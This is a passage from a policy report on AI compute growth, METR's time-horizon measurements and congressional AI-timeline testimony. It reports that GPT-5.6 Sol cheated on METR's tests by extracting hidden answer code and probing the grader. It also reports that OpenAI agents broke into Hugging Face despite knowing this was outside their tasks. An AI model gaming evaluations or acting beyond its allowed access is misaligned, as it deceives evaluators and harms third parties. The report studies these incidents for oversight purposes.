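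| Lyzhov, as summarised by Sevilla and colleagues | 2018 to 2020 | More than 2 years | Less than 1.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all notable systems | 2010 to 2022 | 5.6 months | 4.4-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, unusually large systems | Late 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
| Epoch AI, top ten systems by compute, AlphaGo outliers left out | 2018 to 2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2-fold |
| Epoch AI, leading language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

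Much of the disagreement is about how to treat AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, so growth measured from one record to the next would have seemed to almost stop. Epoch AI treats AlphaGo Zero and its sister program AlphaGo Master as outliers, because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. OpenAI's series ended with one of these outliers, and Brockman then projected that trend five years ahead.

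Brockman's analogy of a phone battery whose life grows from 800 years to 100 million implies that the computing used in the largest training runs would grow about 125,000-fold more by mid-2023. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of 3 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3, AlphaGo Zero used about 2 × 10^23, so the largest run of mid-2023 would have used about 2.5 × 10^28. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 by Epoch AI's estimate. That is 100 times AlphaGo Zero's total, but the projection was still too high by a factor of more than 1,000. Even Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, a fiftieth of the level projected for 2023. Companies may have done larger runs that outsiders don't know about.

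His spoken five-year forecast was badly wrong. His written testimony was more cautious, saying that existing technology allowed "substantial increases in compute each year" for at least five years. This was more accurate, although the compute record hardly rose between 2017 and 2020. He was also right that AI computing would keep growing faster than Moore's law. Doubling every 18 months, as one version of the law predicts, would have given about 12-fold growth between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4.

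Some of the critics were too pessimistic about further scaling. The report's summary on CSET's website predicted that progress would require a partial move away from "more compute" and towards other approaches, perhaps including more specialised systems such as AlphaFold. Instead, developers kept enlarging their general-purpose models. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. At 5-fold a year, compute grows about 3,000-fold in five years, compared with about 145,000-fold if it doubles every 3.5 months.

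How long even the slower growth can last is uncertain. Longer training has supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Developers would reach that limit around 2027. The supply of chips is another constraint. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the growth rate of the training runs. Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while if developers train for longer or use a larger share of the chips. Developers have some room to increase their share, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

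Epoch AI nonetheless expects the main trends to continue through 2030. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, thought developers could reach about a million times GPT-4's effective compute within the cost and hardware limits it foresaw. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing, so this figure isn't comparable with the others here.

### What the larger models could do

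The biggest change since 2018 was in what developers used this computing to train. The largest training run known to Congress at the time of the hearing had produced a program that played Go, while the largest five years later had produced GPT-4, a general-purpose model that could write computer code. Bill Foster's guess at the hearing that more computing alone would bring a huge leap forward was a good one. The Transformer was already a year old, and much of what followed came from training larger versions of it on more data.

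Anyone who told the members in 2018 to expect little change within five years would have been wrong, even though compute grew far less than Brockman expected. This supports his argument about preparing for uncertainty. It also shows that compute alone predicts ability poorly. A forecaster who knew in advance how many operations GPT-4 would use could not have inferred that it would write code.

GPT-4 and its successors have not settled the question of general AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. They included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the standard it sets for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its staff do research on AI, so the result is weak evidence about jobs such as nursing or plumbing. But Grok 4's training run was already about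 a billion times the size of AlexNet's, and a legislator could not have predicted the test results from that figure alone.

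## What can the newer trend lines tell a policymaker?

Since 2025, policymakers have had a trend line for what AI models can do, as well as one for the compute used to train them. METR measures how long tasks take people, then estimates the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, which it calls the model's time horizon. The best models' time horizons have grown quickly on every version of this measure. The exact pace is much less certain, and in 2026 the strongest models became too capable for the test to measure well.

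### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, picking out which of four files is a shell script (a small program of typed commands), takes a person about three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

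The researchers timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, as they did the tasks. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers defined a task's length as the average time of the successful attempts, and estimated it for 21 tasks that had no human times. Each AI system tried each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a pass or a fail.

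Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers could fit a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the formula gives one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually work several times faster than people on tasks they can complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of completing every two-hour task. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at around 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's web page tracking these estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours,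 always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. On the best-fitting line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### Why the doubling time has several values

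In January 2026, METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, which gives new estimates for 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The doubling time depends on both the starting year and the set of tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (pre-2023 models keep their old scores) | 3.6-fold |
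| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Each column shows faster growth in recent years, which is fairly good evidence that progress sped up. But if a legislator hears "207 days" in one briefing and "89 days" in the next, some of the difference comes from the new tasks, not from AI. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the line between them steeper. Kwa and colleagues also said they had low confidence in the recent trend because it was based on only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025.

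Errors in a single model's score affect projected dates less than they seem to. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which cut recent time horizons by up to 20 per cent. The largest cuts equal about a third of a doubling, which at the 89-day rate delays a projected date by about a month.

### From 12 hours to a working month

A worked example shows how much a projected date depends on the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues used one working month, or 167 hours, as their milestone, partly because new employees often start to produce value for their employer after about that long.

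Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, according to a research note from METR (2026) on how sensitive the estimates are. Getting from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings. The note also supports two lower starting points. On METR's private tasks, the model's horizon was only 7 hours 11 minutes. METR's figures also imply that it could reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 70 minutes.

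The table below counts forward from early February 2026 using three doubling times: METR's fastest, the original long-run one, and four months. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an analysis on an online forum, gives four months as the slope of the newer data. The table also assumes that the 80% horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon, as it did in the 2025 paper.

| Doubling time | 50% success, from 12 hours | 50% success, private tasks, from 7 hours 11 minutes | 80% success, from 70 minutes |
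|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | March 2027 | November 2027 |
| Four months | May 2027 | August 2027 | June 2028 |
| 207 days | April 2028 | September 2028 | February 2030 |

These dates illustrate how much the result depends on the assumed rate of progress and the success threshold, and should not be read as forecasts. They are all for the same model and the same milestone, yet they are up to three years apart. Requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 adds ten months at the fastest rate and nearly two years at the slowest.

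All three rates are far faster than Moore's law. If horizons doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, the month-long milestone would arrive in late 2033. A witness could truthfully tell a committee that AI abilities are growing faster than Moore's law, but the committee would still not know whether to prepare for 2027 or 2030.

Kwa and colleagues' own central estimate was mid-2029, later than most of the dates in the table. They also used the 207-day rate, but started from the trend line rather than the best model. Traced back from mid-2029, their line implies a horizon of less than three hours in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, or about 7 on the private tasks. Both figures are well above the line, which is another reason to think the long-run rate is now too slow.

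The shape of the curve is also uncertain. METR found that steady doubling fitted the data up to early 2025 much better than a straight line did, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But in the forum analysis, four different models fit the newer data equally well and give very different forecasts. Thomas Kwa, the 2025 paper's lead author, discussed one reason for the uncertainty in a note for METR (2026). A general AI could arguably do tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and growth would have to outpace any fixed doubling time before then. In a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, changing only the setting for how sharply growth speeds up moves the forecast arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

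Projections further ahead soon stop meaning much. Over the three years a law might take to pass, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 470 hours (almost three working months) at the 207-day rate, or about 60,000 hours (30 working years) at the 89-day rate. Kwa calls speculation about such long horizons "fraught". An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. METR's tasks can't be used to tell which, because they involve no exchanges with a person.

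The slower projection is still useful to someone drafting that law. If the long-run trend holds, by the time the law takes effect models will be handling software tasks nearly 40 times as long as those they handle now. A rule written around what models cannot do today would probably be out of date by then.

### The test is running out of hard tasks

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had human times for just five of those. No task in the test is longer than 30 hours, so the month-long milestone is more than five times the length of the longest task any model has attempted there.

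There are so few long tasks that a handful can change a model's score a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours, but only 7 hours on private tasks alone, and almost all of the gap came from a small group of published AI research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one problem that its predecessor had always failed. Such a jump could mean that the model had seen the answers in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thought the scores looked legitimate and took the gap as a sign of how noisy the results are.

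The human times are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 per cent of the researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest probably include several that are actually shorter, which inflates the estimates for the best models. Correcting for this might lower the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 per cent, though METR is very uncertain about the size of the correction.

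On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its tracker. It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Seven weeks later, a different problem turned out to be larger. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same testing software. In one task, the model dug out hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its trial submissions to find out how the test would mark it. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

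| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the strictest count but had already passed the month-long milestone on the most generous one. The two counts differ by about 4.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress even at one doubling every 89 days.

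METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is sensible for most purposes, since an employer who asks for working software does not want a model that fools the test. But the rule may understate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly. For someone worried about AI systems breaking into computers, the cheating is evidence of a relevant skill.

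METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was probably the best judgment available, but because METR used the trend to interpret the new measurement, a legislator could not treat the result as fresh confirmation that the trend had continued.

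The conditions of the test also matter. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR wrote that it had not changed any conclusions because of their review. It also warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Software tasks and the rest of work

A model's horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa's note puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A single number for "AI" therefore hides an enormous range, and most official definitions of general AI require breadth. In their paper, Kwa and colleagues forecast AI that could do month-long software tasks, which they did not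 equate with AI that could do any month-long task.

The growth rate of AI time horizons seems to vary less across domains than their length does. A follow-up listed in METR's *Featured Research* examined nine other benchmarks, covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving, and found horizons growing at rates broadly similar to the original seven-month doubling. This is the best evidence that the trend isn't specific to METR's own tasks. It suggests that abilities that are far behind today may also improve quickly, but some have a long way to go. At a seven-month doubling time, an ability with a horizon 100 times shorter than another's is almost four years behind it.

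In another check, Kwa and colleagues found a much shorter doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They suspected that this was too short because people had underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which lowered the scores of older models and made the rise steeper.

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. A computer can score them, the instructions are clear, and nobody needs to know a project's history. Models did worse on the messier tasks in the set but improved at a similar rate. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests.

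The human comparison also makes the models look more capable than they would against experienced insiders. The people METR timed were skilled but new to each task, like a contractor on the first day. When METR compared contractors with its own staff on a small set of fixes to its internal code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 12-hour task would take an experienced insider between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

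An AI that succeeds half the time is of limited use for much of this work, though it can be valuable if the user can quickly check its answers and throw away the failures. Kwa points out that some tasks need a success rate of 98 per cent or more to be worth automating, particularly where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. To measure horizons at a 99 per cent success rate, METR would need far more tasks than it has. Each range of task lengths would need about 300 very different tasks, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

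### What senators heard in September 2026

METR's president, Chris Painter, testified on 30 September 2026 at a hearing on AI agents acting outside human control, held by a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Two months earlier, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. Painter told the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

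*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), an article on the news site Broadband Breakfast, reported a claim that agents had become capable enough to complete tasks that would take human experts days. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), from earlier in the year, similarly described agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks. But it limited this to work where progress is easy to check, such as rebuilding an existing program or finding security flaws. Agents were significantly weaker at work that called for strategic judgment or anticipating an opponent.

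Krishnan's one-sentence account of the claim omits both of those conditions and the success rate. Someone who read only the news report could reasonably conclude that agents can do several days of any expert's work. A five-minute statement could include the main limits by saying that the best agents succeed about half the time at easily checked software tasks that take a skilled newcomer a day or more.

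Painter mainly asked for the government and companies to tell the public more about what leading models can do, how well their safeguards work and what incidents occur. The limits of METR's own test are a good reason to do this. If outsiders no longer have enough hard tasks to measure the strongest models, legislators will depend more on what companies learn from their own use of those models.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, testified at the same hearing and proposed a different use for trend lines, as a way for senators to check whether AI companies were really slowing down. The heads of several companies had agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", or slow the development of the most advanced models. Kokotajlo (2026) said in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that if they did so, the trend lines of progress towards automated AI research at Anthropic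 and OpenAI would "bend downwards".

This test is attractive because it does not require agreement on a date for general AI, but it would be slow to give an answer if METR's horizons were the measure. If companies slowed down enough to move from an 89-day doubling time to a 207-day one, the best model's horizon after six months would be a little less than half of what it would otherwise have been. METR's estimates for individual models have typically been uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, and by more for the latest ones. So Congress would need closer to a year of results, on a test with enough long tasks, to be reasonably sure that anything had changed. Companies' internal figures might show a change sooner, but the companies would be reporting on themselves.

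Sarma and colleagues advised US officials to decide in advance what evidence would make them change their plans. One trigger they suggested was AI that can complete "multiweek software engineering projects" autonomously. If that happens, officials should revise any plan that assumes general AI is a long way off.

A few months after they wrote this, METR reported that agents could recreate some complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take a person weeks. Whether the trigger has been met depends on details that the short version leaves out. Rebuilding a program is a software project, but the agent can check its work against the finished product, whereas most multiweek projects begin with people who are unsure what they want. An agency that adopts such a trigger would need to specify the kind of project, the success rate and who judges the results, preferably before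 a model comes close to meeting it.

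## What have witnesses told legislators about timing, and how have their answers aged?

In 2016, a witness told the Senate that general AI might be a century away. By 2025, witnesses were giving Congress dates only a few years ahead, though often for something other than general AI. Most of these forecasts cannot be scored yet, because the date has not arrived or the witness named no event that an outsider could check. Of the forecasts whose dates have passed, the clearest was about how long a task AI agents would be able to do, and it came true early.

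| Date | Body | Witness | Event | Answer | What can be said now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2016 | Senate Commerce subcommittee | Greg Brockman, OpenAI | General AI | "ten to a hundred years away" | The range runs from late 2026 to 2116 |
| July 2023 | House Armed Services subcommittee | Klon Kitchen, American Enterprise Institute | General AI within five years | "aspirational" | Open until July 2028 |
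| July 2023 | House Armed Services subcommittee | Haniyeh Mahmoudian, DataRobot | General AI | "obviously not five years" | Open until July 2028 |
| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI that fills every gap in a bioweapon maker's knowledge | "substantial risk" in 2 to 3 years | The period ended in July 2026, with no agreed test |
| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Yoshua Bengio, Mila | Human-level intelligence | "within a few years or decades" | Almost impossible to prove wrong |
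| 17 September 2024 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | William Saunders, formerly OpenAI | General AI | As little as three years | Earliest date is September 2027 |
| 25 June 2025 | House China committee | Jack Clark, Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | "late 2026 or early 2027" | Looks too early on a plain reading |
| 25 June 2025 | House China committee | Mark Beall, AI Policy Network | General AI | Unknown, perhaps sooner than anyone is ready for | No date to score |
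| 17 September 2025 | House Oversight subcommittee | Samuel Hammond, Foundation for American Innovation | Agents that do eight-hour tasks | 8 to 14 months | Came true early, at a 50 per cent success rate |
| 17 September 2025 | House Oversight subcommittee | Samuel Hammond | Human-level AI | Leaned towards 2029 | Open |
| 17 September 2025 | House Oversight subcommittee | Nicol Turner Lee, Brookings Institution | The "singularity" | Longer than 2026 | No date to score |
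| 30 September 2026 | Senate disaster management subcommittee | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Automated AI research | About 50 per cent by the end of 2028 | Open, and one result cannot settle it |

### Forecasts that have fallen due

Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, forecast to a House Oversight subcommittee that AI agents would be able to do tasks filling a person's eight-hour workday in eight to 14 months, between May and November 2026 (transcript, House Oversight Committee, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025). He started from METR's first estimate of GPT-5's time horizon, 2 hours 17 minutes, and calculated how long two doublings would take at four to seven months each.

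Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than five months after Hammond spoke, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. The event he predicted came sooner than he expected. Part of the difference comes from METR's enlarged set of test tasks, which also raised GPT-5's score to about three and a half hours. With that starting point and Hammond's own doubling times, the horizon would have reached eight hours between February and May 2026.

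But he left out the 50 per cent success rate and told the members that GPT-5 "can coherently execute" tasks of that length. Claude Opus 4.6 would have disappointed a member who took the forecast to mean that a model could reliably do a day's work.

Hammond also thought it "plausible" that the first superintelligent AI scientists and mathematicians would exist by the end of 2025. There was no consensus by then that they did, but no outcome could have proved him wrong because he had only called it plausible.

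In July 2023, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave senators a timeline for AI's misuse in making biological weapons, but not for general AI. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he divided the risks into short-term ones such as bias, medium-term ones from misuse, and long-term ones from truly autonomous models that might threaten humanity. He put a date only on the medium-term risks. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon need knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had studied this for six months with biosecurity experts and found that AI could fill in some of these steps "incompletely and unreliably". If the trend continued for two to three years, he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them.

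That period ended in July 2026, and it is hard to say whether he was right. He forecast an ability, so the absence of a large attack does not refute him. Expert-level answers from a model don't confirm the forecast either, because a novice would still have to do the laboratory work. A fair test would compare untrained people attempting the hard steps with and without the best models. Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told the House China committee in 2025 that models that improve at science also become good at "the dangerous parts of science". This fits Amodei's forecast, but Clark works for Amodei's company and did not claim that AI had filled every gap.

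### Forecasts that are still open

The oldest forecast, Brockman's estimate that general AI was ten to a hundred years away, also has the widest range. He gave it at a Senate hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", according to The Register's news report *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016). The hearing's chairman, Ted Cruz, billed it as Congress's first on AI, according to the Office of Sen. Ted Cruz, in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. Brockman thought it more useful to work on questions that people could already answer, which would also help with later ones such as job losses. This was sensible advice, since Congress couldn't tell from his range whether general AI would arrive in 2026 and require urgent work, or in 2116 and require none yet.

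Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern neural networks, gave a range nearly as wide. More usefully, he told senators that he and many other leading researchers had thought human-level intelligence was decades or even centuries away, until systems like ChatGPT surprised them into revising their estimates. He worried most about the short end of the new range, "say, 5 years", because governments would need longer than that to prepare. His argument requires only that five years be likely enough to justify starting early, not that it be the most likely answer.

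Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave no date at the same hearing. He said that many researchers saw general AI "on the horizon", but that language models were only "a piece of the puzzle" and that nobody yet knew the shape of the piece or where it fitted. He defined general AI as machines that match or exceed human capabilities "in every relevant dimension", which is stricter than most official definitions.

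Clark's forecast is the next one due, and how it fares will depend on which of his wordings one uses. In June 2025 he defined powerful AI as something like "a country of geniuses in a data center". The hearing lasted 100 minutes, and in the transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party he dates advanced AI in at least five ways:

- In his opening statement, powerful AI "could be buildable" by late 2026 or early 2027.
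- To Darin LaHood, who asked about a moratorium on state AI laws, he said that extremely powerful systems "are going to be built" in about 18 months.
- To Seth Moulton, he said that very powerful systems would come in "single-digit years".
- To Jill Tokuda, he said that Congress should be ready to discuss the effects on society in three or four years.
- To Ro Khanna, who wanted a deadline for safety tests, he said that powerful AI "arrives" at the end of 2026 or early 2027.

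A technology can be buildable before anyone builds it, and "single-digit years" could mean 2034. Clark may have seen these as the same forecast, stated with different precision. When Hammond cited Clark to another committee three months later, Hammond used one of the firmer versions, in which transformative AI would "arrive" as soon as the end of 2026.

Clark's date now looks too early under the firmer wording. Kokotajlo told senators on 30 September 2026 that AIs were writing almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, but that the companies were only starting to train them to do the whole research process. In November, Epoch AI found that none of six leading models met the standard it sets for its own employees, which a country of geniuses would presumably have met. Companies may have stronger unreleased systems, and early 2027 is not over, so Clark could still be right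 about what was buildable.

Kokotajlo's forecast is better formed than most. In his text of the testimony, he says that AI research could be automated "any year now", and his own guess is a 50 per cent chance by the end of 2028. He says that people, who now act as managers of AI employees, would then become more like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs. An investigator inside a company could roughly check for this by asking whether people still directed the daily work.

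A forecast of 50 per cent allows equally for both results, so nobody will be able to say in 2029 that he was simply right or wrong. Forecasters can only be graded over many predictions, by checking that about half of the events they rate at 50 per cent happen. A probability is still much more useful to a legislator than a word like "aspirational", because a senator can ask the next witness for a number too and see how much the two disagree.

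The witnesses were also predicting when different things would happen. AI could automate research at a software company without being able to nurse a patient. Hammond drew this distinction when he said that AI might soon prove new theorems while robots remained many years from outperforming people at every physical task. He leaned towards 2029 for human-level AI, which is consistent with that statement only if "human-level" excludes much physical work. Treating every date in the table as an estimate for general AI would make the witnesses seem to agree or disagree far more than they did.

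### What sceptical witnesses argued

A week before Amodei and Bengio testified, three experts told a House Armed Services subcommittee that general AI would take longer than Elon Musk thought, according to Fox News' *House committee experts bash Elon Musk's predictions for AI*. Khanna said Musk had told the subcommittee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, that general AI was five to six years away. Khanna was surprised and asked the witnesses what they thought.

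Kitchen, a fellow at a conservative think tank, instead expected "increasingly agile and capable foundation models" (large general-purpose models). Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at a software company, agreed that the timeline was aspirational but said AI was heading in that direction, because the newest models could do some tasks that nobody had trained them for. Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, called the subject a "distraction" from learning to use existing AI. Fox News counted him among those who expected a longer wait, although the remark it quotes is about priorities and includes no date.

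The public was less sceptical. In a survey that same month by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, most Americans expected general AI within five years, according to an opinion article in Time. The survey doesn't prove the experts wrong, and the five years are not up. But neither Kitchen nor Mahmoudian is quoted as naming an ability that would take longer than five years to develop, so Khanna had little except their confidence to weigh against Musk's estimate.

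Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, had given the Senate a more specific reason in 2016. He compared AI systems to "idiot savants" that were "only able to search the space we prescribe really well". The description was fair at the time, and it gave senators a specific limitation to track. By 2023 it no longer fitted the best models, as Mahmoudian's remark about untrained tasks shows. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who testified alongside Moore, said there was a lot of hype about general AI and asked people to "reflect and review what's possible".

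Turner Lee, who studies technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told the Oversight subcommittee in 2025 that she was "far more skeptical" of general AI and of existential threats for the foreseeable future, "simply because we just do not know enough". When a member asked for a date, she said it would take longer because the idea was still rather hypothetical. Not knowing enough is a good reason to distrust a confident date, but it doesn't support a late date over an early one. She made a stronger argument about priorities: criminals were already using cloned voices to trick elderly people into sending money, and she feared that Congress would neglect consumers in the rush to innovate.

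Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, told the same subcommittee that she agreed about timing. She said people still needed to supervise AI and that it was adding to what they could do. Both points were about AI in 2025, and an advocate of short timelines could accept them. Her association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, wanted a ten-year pause in enforcing state AI laws. Turner Lee opposed that pause, so sceptics about general AI did not agree on regulation.

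Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist who testified with Clark and Beall, would not make a forecast. He thought it "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how AI competition would develop or how people would adopt the technology. When Moulton asked him which norms an international agreement on AI should contain, Mahnken said uncertainty made such an agreement a distant prospect, and that he wished he had an answer.

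Other sceptics talked more about danger than about dates. In September 2023, Bill Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed the idea of uncontrollable AI at a Senate Judiciary hearing. At a House Oversight roundtable in April 2026, Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told members "I don't think it's going to kill us". He still wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously, because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work". This account of the roundtable comes from *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Dave Min's office.

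Three months after the roundtable, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Kokotajlo testified that the agents knew the break-in was outside their assigned tasks and did it anyway. The incident is evidence against any claim that AI systems stay within the limits people set. It is much weaker evidence about whether a future general AI would be impossible to control, since nobody claims these agents were general AI.

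### How members repeated the dates

Legislators often gave a shorter timeline than the witness had when they repeated a forecast. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the July 2023 Senate hearing, had read the written testimony in advance. In his opening remarks he said that several witnesses had put the worst biological dangers two years away, and that "it may be shorter". Amodei then testified that they were two to three years away.

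Blumenthal chaired another hearing in September 2024, with people who had worked inside AI companies. Time quotes him as saying that general AI was "here and now" and that the latest prediction was one to three years. Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who testified that day, thought it might take as little as three years, which was the longest estimate Blumenthal gave. Blumenthal may have had other forecasters in mind, but anyone who heard only him would have expected general AI by September 2027 at the latest.

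A date was attributed to the wrong person even faster at the Oversight hearing in 2025. Nancy Mace, who chaired it, said that according to Musk the "singularity" could come as early as 2026, and asked Hammond to define the word. He said it could mean either a point beyond which nobody can predict the future or the moment when AIs can build their own successors. He called 2026 "pretty aggressive" but expected something like the second to happen this decade. Minutes later, John McGuire told Hammond, "you said you think singularity, based on your experience, will be 2026". McGuire then asked Turner Lee for her date, and Hammond had no chance to correct him.

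Musk's date for the singularity, at least as Mace reported it, has not held up well. If AI companies were only starting to train AIs for the whole research process at the end of September 2026, AIs were not yet building their successors without people. Mace also said people in the technology industry had told her it would take "a thousand days or 2,000 days". Counting from the hearing, that is mid-2028 to early 2031, which is closer to Hammond's and Kokotajlo's views.

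Famous names and films come up throughout these hearings. In 2016, the Senate committee quoted Musk's comparison of building AI to "summoning the demon" when it asked about long-term risks, and Beall used the same phrase in 2025. Khanna based his 2023 question on what Musk had told another member in conversation. Witnesses could not examine the reasoning behind a thirdhand remark, so they could only say how plausible the number sounded.

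Russell's written testimony recounts how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933. Blumenthal read this out, followed it with the Manhattan Project and the moon landing, and concluded that people had been wrong "again and again" about the limits of human ingenuity. The example is a good warning against certainty, but it only shows people underestimating progress, whereas the founders of AI overestimated it in 1956.

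Speakers have used films for different purposes. Raja Krishnamoorthi's clip from *The Matrix* in 2025 showed members what losing control might look like, but not how likely it was or when it might happen. The blogger thezvi complained in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that the clip wasn't from that film. Kokotajlo used a film more carefully in 2026. METR had been allowed six days at OpenAI to investigate one of several incidents, and he compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park while being barred from asking about the other dinosaur escapes. Senators could understand his complaint about access and check the facts behind it. At the April 2026 roundtable, Eric Burlison praised one company's automated factories as the closest thing to *Star Trek* he had ever seen.

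### From whether to who gets there first

General AI was a side issue at the 2016 Senate hearing. Senators mostly asked about keeping the United States ahead, paying for research and deciding who is liable when an intelligent computer makes a mistake. *Statement of Greg Brockman* called the hearing "an important first opportunity" for senators to understand AI's potential effects. In 2018, a House member asked two witnesses why they disagreed about how soon general AI could come.

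In July 2023, Khanna asked how long it would take. In the Senate that month, much of the discussion was about losing control of AI. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a forum post, was planned as a handful of quotations about threats to human survival but reports finding "a surprising amount". Bengio reminded the senators that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told them that if the technology went wrong, it could go "terribly wrong", but the warning as Bengio quoted it had no date. Blumenthal first asked the witnesses about the 2024 election because "there's nothing that focuses the attention of Congress" like an election.

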